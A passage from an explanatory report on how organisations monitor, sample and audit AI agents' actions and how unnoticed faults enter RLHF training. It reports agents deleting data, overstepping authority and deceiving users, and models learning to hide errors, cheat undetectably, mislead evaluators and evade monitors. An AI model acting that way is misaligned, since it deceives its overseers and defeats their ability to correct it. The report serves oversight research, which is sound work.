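The last column is the control, where the same models had an open instruction and reported almost every danger in the same cases, so a lack of medical knowledge cannot explain the omissions. Two other language models judged whether each answer mentioned the finding, and they agreed almost perfectly. Shin also checked some of their decisions by hand. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, perhaps because the hazards were more obvious.

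Shin then repeated the gorilla experiment with images. He added a star or a faint disc in different positions to 12 medical images and asked the models either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything they could see. While counting ribs, the two GPT models never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the models mentioned it between 79% and 96% of the time. Two of the 12 images were duplicates and two were not X-rays, but removing these did not change the direction of the results.

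One objection to calling this blindness is that a model told to report only the nodule is obeying when it leaves out everything else, which makes the middle column of the table unsurprising. Shin replies that people also miss the gorilla because of an instruction, to count passes. But people who miss the gorilla usually cannot report it when asked afterwards, while a model may well have processed the dangerous finding and left it out as irrelevant. Shin also says that the effect probably lies in what models report and not in a human-like limit on what they take in. The column for the detailed work-up is more troubling, because that instruction did not forbid the model to mention anything else, and a doctor would want to know about a dangerous finding.

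Whether a model failed to detect a danger or detected it and didn't report it makes little difference to a reviewer who depends on the model's output, but it does affect the remedy. In a further test with 24 scenarios, Shin gave a second model an open-ended instruction to look for what the first had left out, and it recovered every omitted finding, which human second readers rarely do.

The study did not test monitors or agents' trajectories. The four models in these experiments were also smaller or older than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was using as a monitor in April. Results varied widely across the seven models Shin tested, and one leading model reliably mentioned dangers whatever its task. A company therefore can't tell from these results whether its monitor has this weakness. The mass deletions at Anthropic look like a similar failure, because the monitor flagged them but a filter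 focused on the most serious risks dropped them. Adding an open-ended reading might have kept them, but it would also produce many more flags for the same 50 places a week.

### The case for the filter

Without monitors, the safety reviewers would find almost nothing. If one trajectory in 10,000 contains something seriously wrong, reviewers who read fifty random trajectories a week would see such a case about once every four years. If monitors could select trajectories so that one in ten had a real problem, the same reviewers would see five a week.

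There is some evidence that monitors find things people miss. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and also found incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The additional incidents are the stronger evidence. Employees can report only what they notice, so matching their reports shows that the monitor catches what people can see, but not how much both miss. Similarly, Anthropic's process found several instances of dishonesty by Mythos Preview that nobody had detected any other way.

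METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* makes a broader case for routine monitoring. In 25 of the incidents it lists, an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer inspection. But no agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its records in any of these incidents, so METR concludes that ordinary monitoring could have caught them all. However, a catalogue can include only incidents that somebody discovered, so an agent that had covered its tracks completely would be unlikely to appear in it. Monitoring also has to be switched on, and it mostly wasn't for the evaluations in which Claude models reached real systems.

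A filter can also miss most individual cases and still reveal a pattern. Anthropic argues that a model willing to do something seriously harmful would probably try more than once. If each attempt had only a 10% chance of reaching a reviewer, the chance of at least one in 20 reaching a reviewer would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. This is a good reason to value even a weak filter when the harm is reversible and the company can correct the model afterwards. It helps less when the first attempt does permanent harm, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a file. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but a filter that ignores one kind of action will tend to ignore it every time. For example, Anthropic's filter twice failed to pass on a mass deletion.

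## What happens when unnoticed actions enter training

When a deployed agent wrongly deletes a file and nobody notices, the harm is usually limited to that file. If developers then train the next version of the agent on that run, the new version can learn to repeat the mistake.

### From a rating to a habit

Many companies train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual three stages. Developers first train a model to imitate good example answers. People then compare pairs of its outputs, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores outputs. Finally, developers adjust the original model to produce higher-scoring outputs, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

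Suppose a rater approves the run in which the agent repaired the date function and deleted the tax settings. One score covers all forty steps, so training on that run makes both the repair and the deletion more likely. If deletions have no effect on ratings, this effect should roughly cancel out over many runs, because runs without a deletion are rated just as highly. But nothing discourages the deletion, and some faults raise ratings. An agent that deletes a failing test can report that every test passes. A rater who doesn't notice the deletion will probably prefer that run to one in which the agent admits it could not fix the problem.

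### When a shortcut pays

A simple model shows how often raters must notice such a shortcut to discourage it. Let g be the extra reward it earns compared with honest work, c the penalty if a rater notices it, and q the chance of that happening. On average the shortcut gains g − qc, so training favours it when

q < g/c

With a gain of g = 1 from the shortcut and a penalty of c = 5, the shortcut loses its advantage when q, the chance of detection, reaches 0.2. Suppose raters inspect 10% of runs, a far larger share than safety staff read in deployment, and recognise 40% of the faults in them. Then q is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and the shortcut gains 1 − 0.04 × 5 = 0.8 on average. Even if raters recognised every fault in those runs, q would rise only to 0.1. To remove the advantage while recognising 40% of faults, raters would have to inspect half of all runs, or developers would have to raise the penalty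 to 25.

The model assumes that raters never penalise honest work by mistake, that every run is equally likely to be inspected, and that the agent tries the shortcut often enough for training to reinforce it. It also treats q as fixed, which is probably its weakest assumption. If q starts at 0.3, training will make the shortcut less common, but the prevalence effect may then push q below 0.2, and training will favour the shortcut again. Training might therefore settle at a low rate of shortcuts instead of eliminating them.

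*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports an experiment close to the threshold model. A small language model was given coding problems that it could either solve or cheat on, and simulated monitors that made random errors penalised cheating. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the average reward was about 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for honest attempts, after accounting for failed attempts and false alarms. How well the language model learned to solve the problems was consistent with this kind of comparison. Light, infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating. Easier problems reduced it, as the threshold model predicts, because honest work then receives more reward and g is smaller.

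Some shortcuts are also more likely to be noticed than others. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a monitor a blind spot. Their model solved arithmetic puzzles and supplied its own test of each answer. It could cheat by supplying a test that anything would pass, which the monitor always detected, or by leaving one of the puzzle's rules out of the test, which the monitor never detected. Penalties eliminated the trivial tests, but the model came to leave out the rule in about 26% of runs, up from 1.6% before this training. The size of the penalty made little difference, as expected when the chance of being noticed is zero. A developer who relied on the monitor could have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

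Ward and his co-authors also tested a remedy that doesn't change the reward. When the monitor flags a run, training changes only a set of extra parameters, which the developers remove at the end. Cheating of every kind then fell almost to zero. Because detectable cheating still earned its full reward during training, the model gained nothing by switching to the undetectable kind. The method needs a monitor that can recognise some of the cheating, so it offers little protection against a fault that no monitor has flagged.

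### Raters who see only part of a run

A rater can also miss a fault because the screen does not show it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gave an early mathematical analysis of this problem. In its model, the rater sees a log of the run, forms a belief about what probably happened, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as though the rater had seen everything, so even with unlimited ratings it finds the behaviour that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best behaviour.

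For any run, let G be its true value and G_obs the value the rater expects it to have after seeing the log. The rater overestimates the run by max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates it by max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and his co-authors define two failures by comparing an agent with one that behaves in the truly best way:

- Deceptive inflation: the agent looks better to the rater, and the rater overestimates it more on average.
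- Overjustification: the rater underestimates the agent less on average, but the agent's true performance is worse.

They proved that any behaviour that looks best but falls short of the true best must show at least one of these failures, provided that the same events always produce the same log and the truly best behaviour does not also look best.

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. Installing only the drivers is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. A failed attempt at CUDA brings the total to −4, or to −5 if the agent also hides the error message. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. When the log does not mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried, and so values the run at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2.

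An agent that hides its errors is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but the rater values it at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5.

| After installing the drivers | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training therefore produces an agent that hides its errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation, even though the rater already suspects a hidden failure half the time. Training would stop rewarding this behavior only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

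Greater suspicion can cause the other failure. Suppose that only 10% of CUDA installations succeed and that the rater is 90% sure a silent log means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 but looks worth −4.4 to the rater. Trying CUDA and showing any error is worth −2.5, both in fact and to the rater, so training favours it. The agent then attempts an installation that will probably fail, only because the attempt shows the rater that nothing is hidden.

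Developers who knew exactly what the rater saw and believed could correct for it by treating each rating as a judgement of what the rater thought had happened. Lang and his co-authors simulated four cases in which standard RLHF failed, and this correction produced the best behaviour in three. It failed in the case shown in the table because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. Developers therefore cannot tell from the ratings how the rater would value each outcome separately. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings there were ambiguous too.

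In practice, developers do not know exactly what raters believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests modelling only the features of a run that matter to the rater. It cites an early experiment in which people watching a video approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. If developers had known that the raters believed the hand was grasping the ball, they could have treated the approval as approval of grasping. The proposal is still theoretical, but a human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) supports its premise. Raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs.

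Inattention makes the correction harder still. A deletion the rater overlooks affects the rating in the same way as one missing from the log. The developers know what was on the screen but not which lines the rater noticed.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes errors harder for people to catch. Models answered questions about long passages, arguing for their answers, and wrote programs. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

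The researchers used substitutes for the evaluators' own judgements as the training signal. For the questions, they used two reward models based on other people's judgements, one task-specific and one general. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
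|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly increased how often the model's outputs were correct. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed every test, and the code was harder to read. When Wen and his co-authors rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

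A later re-examination greatly weakens the question-answering result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could reward an answer for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was right.

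Chandna and colleagues restored the text that had been cut from the passages and used a newer model, Llama 3.1. Training with the general reward model then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. The newer model learned little when trained on the shortened passages, so the missing text clearly mattered. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and they accept that optimising for human feedback can reward a model for misleading people.

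Wen and his co-authors replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They argued that many developers have to shorten inputs, and that withholding the passage imitated the situation of raters who have no time to read it. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of what Lang and his co-authors predicted for raters who see very little, but it is poor evidence about training in which the reward model can see the source and the model being trained has enough information to answer correctly.

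Training can increase both approval and misleading language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared AI assistants before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, responses also contained more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements after RLHF.

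### Automatic checks

Developers can avoid relying on raters' attention by rewarding results that software can verify, such as whether a program passes its tests. But tests reveal faults only in what they cover, and none covered the tax settings. A weak set of tests also accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error does not average out the way raters' random mistakes might.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much harm this does by training a small coding model twice on the same 250 tasks, once with about three tests per task and once with a separate set of about a hundred. With the smaller set, training rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger one. About 48% of these contained real bugs, and the rest failed because of quirks in the tests.

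The weak tests made the model look about eight percentage points better during training than it was, but they did little lasting damage. On new tasks, the model trained with the larger set of tests scored only 0.2 points higher, and Zhang's analysis makes a gap of more than 0.75 points unlikely. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow over the 400 training steps, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes.

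Under the threshold model, this may be because a buggy program that passed earned no more than a correct one, so the bug brought no advantage whenever the AI could write a correct program. In Ward and his co-authors' puzzles, by contrast, cheating was often easier than finding an answer. Zhang used short tasks and small models, so a more capable agent on a longer task might find more errors worth exploiting.

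### AI judges

An AI judge can read every run, while human raters can inspect only some. People need the help. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In some trials, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and many defended the response they had rejected minutes earlier.

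Wu then tested 15 language models as judges by falsely telling them they had chosen the other response. Nine almost always objected. But when one of the nine could no longer see its earlier reasoning, it accepted the false claim 52% of the time instead of 1.5%. When explicitly pressured to change a choice, the typical model changed it in 91% of trials. A judge may therefore catch an error that a rater missed, then drop the objection when the rater disagrees.

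Judges also have blind spots that models can learn to exploit during training. When Wong and colleagues used an AI judge to penalise cheating, most training runs still ended with a model that cheated. Simulated monitors with equal or lower accuracy did better because their errors were random, which left the model no pattern to learn. A judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training. Artificial faults are not always a good test either. Wen and his co-authors tried a detector that had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model trained to write it on cue. It did little better than guessing on their own model's errors.

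Developers may not notice that the ratings they train on are poor. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the preferences used to train a reward model, its accuracy on the standard test fell by less than one percentage point. When half were reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of many responses worked no better than choosing at random, yet the chosen responses' scores kept rising as the number of options grew. Random reversals only roughly approximate the errors caused by missed faults, which tend to lean in the same direction. A monitor trained on reviewers' labels can learn similar errors.

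### Fuller records

The re-examination of Wen and his co-authors' experiment shows the value of giving raters the material they need to check a run. For the deletion, that would include the command and what the tax file was for. But a longer record takes longer to read, and raters may skip much of it. In another of Lang and his co-authors' examples, an agent produces detailed logs the rater does not want, because a distrustful rater would otherwise assume that the agent had skipped part of the work.

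They mention the compromise of combining a few ratings based on the full record with many based on part of it. Even this may not discourage a shortcut that the partial record doesn't show. If raters study the full record of 10% of runs and miss nothing, the penalty must exceed 10 to discourage a shortcut with g = 1. Raising the penalty is also risky, since Wong and his co-authors found that heavy or frequent penalties encouraged their model to evade the monitor.

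## Choosing which actions to review

When an organisation can review only a few of its agents' actions, the simplest way to choose them is at random. This requires no monitor and no theory about where problems are likely to occur. Random review is good at finding common problems but far too slow at finding rare ones.

### Reading at random

Let p be the share of actions that are bad, and q the share of bad actions that a reviewer recognises on reading them. Each randomly chosen action leads to a catch with probability pq. The chance that n readings all fail to produce a catch is (1 − pq)ⁿ, so

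P(at least one catch) = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

Veterinary scientists use this formula to decide how many cattle to test before declaring a region free of a disease. Here, p is the "design prevalence", the lowest rate at which they assume the disease occurs if it is present, and q is the share of infected animals that test positive (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024). The formula leaves out false alarms because vets follow up every positive result until they have confirmed it or ruled it out, and reviewers would have to do the same.

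The table shows how many readings give a 95% chance of at least one catch, and how long they take at 50 a week. Anthropic's staff read roughly that many flagged trajectories each week.

| Share of actions that are bad | Readings if q = 1 | Time | Readings if q = 0.4 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 8 days | 149 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 weeks | 748 | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 14 months | about 7,500 | 3 years |
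| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 11 years | about 75,000 | 29 years |

The top rows show why random checks work well against widespread problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question researchers at AI companies about work that AI largely did for them, to see whether anyone still understands it. If a quarter of all projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. For rarer failures, the paper recommends choosing projects that show signs of trouble, while still picking some at random so that auditors can follow trends.

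### When reviewers find nothing

Most random samples of agents' actions will contain nothing seriously wrong. Some surgeons have similarly reported series of operations with no deaths or complications. For such cases, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule it credits to Hanley: if an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n.

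The "rule of three" follows from the formula above. With a perfect reviewer, the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding nothing satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the reviewer recognises only a share q of bad actions, n readings are worth only nq, and the limit becomes

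p ≈ 3/(nq)

A reviewer who reads 50 random actions a week for a year and finds nothing wrong has read 2,600. If they recognise every bad action, the rate of bad actions is below about 1 in 870. If they recognise only 40% of them, the rate could be as high as 1 in 350. An organisation whose agents take 10 million actions a week could then have up to about 29,000 bad ones every week.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) does this calculation for records of AI agents taking tests, to check whether the tests have flaws, such as an answer left where the agent could read it. To conclude that fewer than 5% of records show a flaw, a reviewer who recognises 80% of flaws has to read about 75 records and find no flaws. A reviewer who recognises half has to read about 120. Very low rates are practically impossible to rule out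 without huge samples. The researchers think such rates are acceptable in a test, but a similar rate of deleted customer data might not be.

All these calculations assume a value for q, unless an organisation measures it with seeded tests. q may also fall as bad actions become rarer, because of the prevalence effect, which would make the true limit higher than the formula suggests.

The 95% means that if the rate were at the limit, a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. How likely a fault is after a clean sample depends partly on how likely it was before, which Meletis and colleagues' "probability of freedom" takes into account. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a new agent has a fault that spoils one action in 1,000. If a perfect reviewer reads 3,000 actions and finds none spoiled, that chance falls to about 5%. If the manager had started at 90%, it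 would still be about 31%.

### Readings that resemble each other

The formula assumes that each reading is independent of the others. Forty actions from one trajectory are not independent, since the same model carried them out for the same user, and if one is harmless the rest probably are too. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the usual correction for animals from the same herd, called the design effect:

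D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of items taken from each group, and ρ measures how alike items in a group are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Dividing the sample size by D gives the number of independent items that would provide the same information. In one of Stevenson's examples, an aid project surveys villages of 75 households to find out how many still use a donated stove. With ρ = 0.2, the design effect D is 15.8, so a whole village provides about as much information as five households scattered across the province.

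Suppose reviewers read 30,000 actions by taking all forty from each of 750 trajectories, again with ρ = 0.2. The design effect is 8.8, so the sample is equivalent to about 3,400 independent readings. If the reviewers find nothing, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 1 in 1,100, instead of the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent readings would give. The 0.2 is a guess for agents' actions, and Stevenson reports typical values of 0 to 0.05 for non-communicable diseases. Even at 0.05, the sample would be equivalent to only about a third as many independent readings.

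Spreading the readings across more trajectories would avoid this loss, but it takes more work. To judge a single deletion, a reviewer may have to read the instructions and the earlier steps. After that, checking the other actions in the same trajectory takes little extra effort.

### Reading what the monitor flags

Reviewing actions at random makes no use of what an organisation already knows about where bad actions occur. Suppose agents take 10 million actions in a week, of which 100 are bad. A monitor flags 10,000 actions, including 80 of the bad ones, and reviewers have time to read 50 actions.

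| | Actions | Bad actions | Average number of bad actions in 50 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from all actions | 10,000,000 | 100 | 0.0005 |
| Chosen from flagged actions | 10,000 | 80 | 0.4 |

Reviewers find a bad action every two or three weeks on average when they read flagged actions, but would find one only every 38 years if they read at random. The monitor makes their time 800 times more productive, even though more than 99% of its flags are false alarms.

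The other 20 bad actions are among the 9,990,000 that the monitor did not flag. If reviewers read only flagged actions, they will never see these 20, and they cannot tell whether the monitor misses 20 bad actions a week or 20,000. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes the same problem on social media. A random sample of flagged posts shows what share of the flags are correct, but someone has to read unflagged posts to learn how many violations the system missed.

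That takes many readings when misses are rare. The paper suggests that the standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically is from the true value, should be at most 20% of the estimate. For a share p estimated from n random readings, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Keeping this at or below 0.2p requires n ≥ 25(1 − p)/p, or about 25,000 readings when one passed post in 1,000 is a violation. In the example with the monitor, only one unflagged action in half a million is bad, so the formula gives about 12.5 million readings, more than the total number of unflagged actions.

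Reading a few random unflagged actions is therefore useful mainly for detecting a badly broken monitor. If reviewers gave five of their 50 weekly readings to unflagged actions, they would find a tenth fewer of the bad actions that were flagged. After a year they would have read 260 unflagged actions, and if they found nothing, the rule of three would put the share of bad actions among them below about 1.2%. If the monitor stopped working altogether in a week when agents were misbehaving often, these readings could expose the failure, but they would give reviewers almost no information about the 20 misses.

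Reviewers can catch more bad actions by dividing the unflagged actions into groups, or strata, and reading more from the riskier ones. Suppose that 20,000 of the unflagged actions are file deletions, and that these include ten of the 20 missed bad actions. If every week is alike, a reviewer who reads 25 random deletions each week has about a 48% chance of reading a bad one within a year, compared with about 0.3% if the 25 are drawn from all the unflagged actions. Meletis and colleagues similarly recommend testing the livestock herds where infection is most likely. But reviewers may misjudge which groups are risky, so it makes sense to read at least a few actions from every group.

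### Counting each find at its proper weight

When reviewers read a larger share of some groups of actions than of others, the share of bad actions in their sample no longer matches the share among all actions. They can correct for this by weighting each action by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, an action that had a one in ten chance of being selected counts as ten actions.

A larger team might review the same 10 million actions by reading one in ten of the flagged actions and one in 10,000 of the unflagged ones, about 2,000 in all. The team should find about eight bad actions among the flagged ones, and since each counts as ten, it correctly estimates a total of 80. Among the 999 unflagged actions it reads, it will usually find no bad ones and conclude that the monitor misses nothing. About once in 500 attempts it will find one, which will count as 10,000 and make the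 monitor seem to catch less than 1% of bad actions. Over many repetitions, the estimates of all bad actions average 100, the true number, but hardly any single estimate of the missed ones is close to correct.

Mohl and colleagues used inverse weighting to test AI scanners, monitors that look for flaws in tests. For each set of tests, they aimed to have people check 25 records that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not. A GPT-5.4 scanner found 93% of the confirmed cases in which an agent could pass by guessing, while a Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanner found only 17% of the confirmed tool failures. Even with extra flagged records in the sample, the researchers struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed flaws, so many of these percentages are imprecise. For example, the GPT-5.4 scanner found an estimated 74% of tool failures, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 100%.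 The people checking could also see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

Large websites face a similar problem every day. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) explains that random samples of YouTube videos usually contain too few violations for an accurate estimate, so Google samples suspicious videos more heavily and corrects for this afterwards. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the formula behind a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. In its usual setting, the chance of selecting a post is proportional to

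w = C × (s + ε)

where C is the number of times people viewed the post, s is a risk score from an existing model, and ε is a small constant. The constant matters because it leaves every post some chance of selection, even one that the model considers perfectly safe. If the risk scores become outdated, the estimates become less precise, but the weighting keeps them from leaning in one direction. A company reviewing agents could let C stand for the damage an action might do, so that reviewers would read more deletions of live data than of temporary files.

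Mistakes by whoever judges the sample can distort these estimates badly. Suppose 0.1% of posts are violations, and the AI model that labels them recognises 90% of violations but also wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless posts. The measured rate will be 0.19%, nearly twice the true one, and more than half of the posts marked as violations will be harmless. If f is the false alarm rate and r is the share of violations recognised, the corrected rate is

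true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

which here gives (0.19% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%. When bad actions are as rare as one in 100,000, the same false alarm rate would produce about a hundred false alarms for every real case. Any small error in f would then swamp the estimate, and people would have to check each reported case individually.

A related method combines an AI judge's verdict on every run with human verdicts on a random few. It corrects the judge's average score by the average difference between the human and AI verdicts, with each difference weighted by the inverse of that run's chance of selection. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in a simulation with 48 kinds of trajectory. When people labelled a random 12% of the runs being evaluated, the average error was about 0.02. Correcting the judge with 600 labels from a separate calibration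 set left an error of 0.19, and even 4,800 such labels left 0.08, partly because many kinds of trajectory had too few labels. The first approach was more accurate because its labels came from the runs being evaluated. But people could read far less than 12% of millions of runs, and the simulation measured overall scores, which are easier to estimate than the frequency of a very rare harm.

### A reviewer who tires

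So far, q has been the same however much a reviewer reads. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan models a reviewer who gets worse as a guard program refers more actions to them. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ referrals is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further action until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there.

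The guard gives each action a risk score and refers those above a threshold to the reviewer. Turan ran the model at different thresholds on 125 agent actions. Of these, 83 should have been stopped or should have required approval. A dangerous action could get through if the guard allowed it or if the tired reviewer approved it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard refers everything |
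|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, referring every action was worse than referring about two thirds of them at every reviewer capacity. Suppose a reviewer has a capacity of 25. Under the formula, their average reliability is about 75% over 65 referrals and 48% over 125. If 40 of the 125 actions are dangerous and the guard includes them all in 65 referrals, the reviewer will catch about 30 of them. If the guard refers all 125, the reviewer will catch only about 19, because they spend more of their best attention on harmless actions. The gain from referring fewer actions was smaller in the simulation because the guard ranked actions poorly and let some dangerous ones through without review.

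Turan assumed the fatigue curve behind this result and tested no people. The reviewers who had an agreement of 0.52 on the 125 actions were also AI personas, and one person's judgements were used as the correct answers. In the formula, reviewers start out perfect and never recover, however long they rest. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' mammogram readers showed no comparable collapse over as many as 200 cases. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, but they rejected only about 17% even at the beginning. If accuracy fell more gradually than Turan assumed, it could be best to refer almost every action.

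Two thirds of Turan's actions needed human attention, but serious harm is rare in real use, so a guard that referred everything there would waste far more of the reviewer's time on harmless actions. An organisation that wants to refer more actions should therefore check whether its reviewers still catch as large a share of the bad ones.

### What it costs to audit every action

An AI model doesn't tire in the way the formula assumes, so a company might have one audit every action, but cost is then the obstacle. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) compared auditing every action with auditing only those that a set of simple rules, called a gate, selected. Some rules matched single actions, such as a shell command containing certain words, and others matched sequences, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something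 outside. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, saw each selected action along with the steps before it.

The researchers used recordings of agents doing office tasks. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrite the gate's rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, aiming for more detections, fewer false alarms and lower cost. They then tested the result on 149 new runs, 81 of them unsafe.

| | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
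|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads or writes, and companies usually pay for models by the token. The tuned gate cut token use by 69% and lowered the detection rate by about nine percentage points. A company that can afford to audit every run would detect more unsafe runs without the gate, but a company that can't may detect more with it. For example, if a company can pay for 47.8 million tokens and 1% of its runs are unsafe, auditing every action would cover 1,000 runs and detect about eight unsafe ones. With the gate, the same budget would cover about 3,300 runs and detect about 24 unsafe ones, if the costs and rates in the table held.

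Zhang and colleagues examined the ten unsafe runs that only the full audit detected. In five, the gate had skipped the action that revealed the problem: a software upgrade, a call to a program the rules did not list, a final report, and two clicks in a web browser. The recordings identified each clicked item by a number, so the gate could not distinguish a "delete" button from a harmless link. In the other five, the auditor saw the relevant actions but judged them too leniently and did not flag the run. The first group might be reduced by also sending the auditor a few random actions that the gate had skipped. If clicks made up a tenth of the skipped actions, a random sample of 50 would include about five, enough for somebody to notice that the gate could not interpret them.

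The detection rates are less certain than they look because the researchers counted refusals as detections. The model's safety guardrails sometimes blocked an audit request, usually because the run contained harmful material. Fourteen of the gate's 59 detections depended on these refusals. If refusals were not counted, the gate's detection rate could be as low as 55.6%, and the full audit's as low as 64.2%. In one case, the word "silently" in a task about taking screenshots was enough to cause a refusal.

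The test set also left out ambiguous runs and contained more unsafe runs than safe ones. If only one run in 10,000 were unsafe, a false alarm rate of 5.9% would produce about 590 false alarms for at most one detection. On a different set of runs, the tuned gate flagged 24.2% of the safe ones. AI auditing would therefore reduce what people have to read, but they would still need a way to choose which flags to review.

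### Unpredictable audits as a deterrent

Audits can also change behaviour before they take place, if people know they might be audited. Bodkin and colleagues expect their audits of researchers to have this effect, citing an experiment published in 1996 by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Under the proposal, auditors study a project without telling the researchers responsible, then hold the meeting soon after notifying them, so that nobody has time to learn what they should already have known. If the researchers fail, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work, but the failure does not count against them personally.

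Random selection helps because it leaves no kind of work exempt. If auditors looked only at large changes, programmers could skip checking the small ones. Even a low audit rate can discourage programmers from routinely skipping checks. If a programmer accepts 200 of an agent's changes a year without reading them, and each has a 2% chance of being audited, there is a 98% chance that at least one will be audited. If auditors recognise the lack of checking only 40% of the time, the chance of being caught is still about 80%. For someone who skips a check only once, it is 0.8%.

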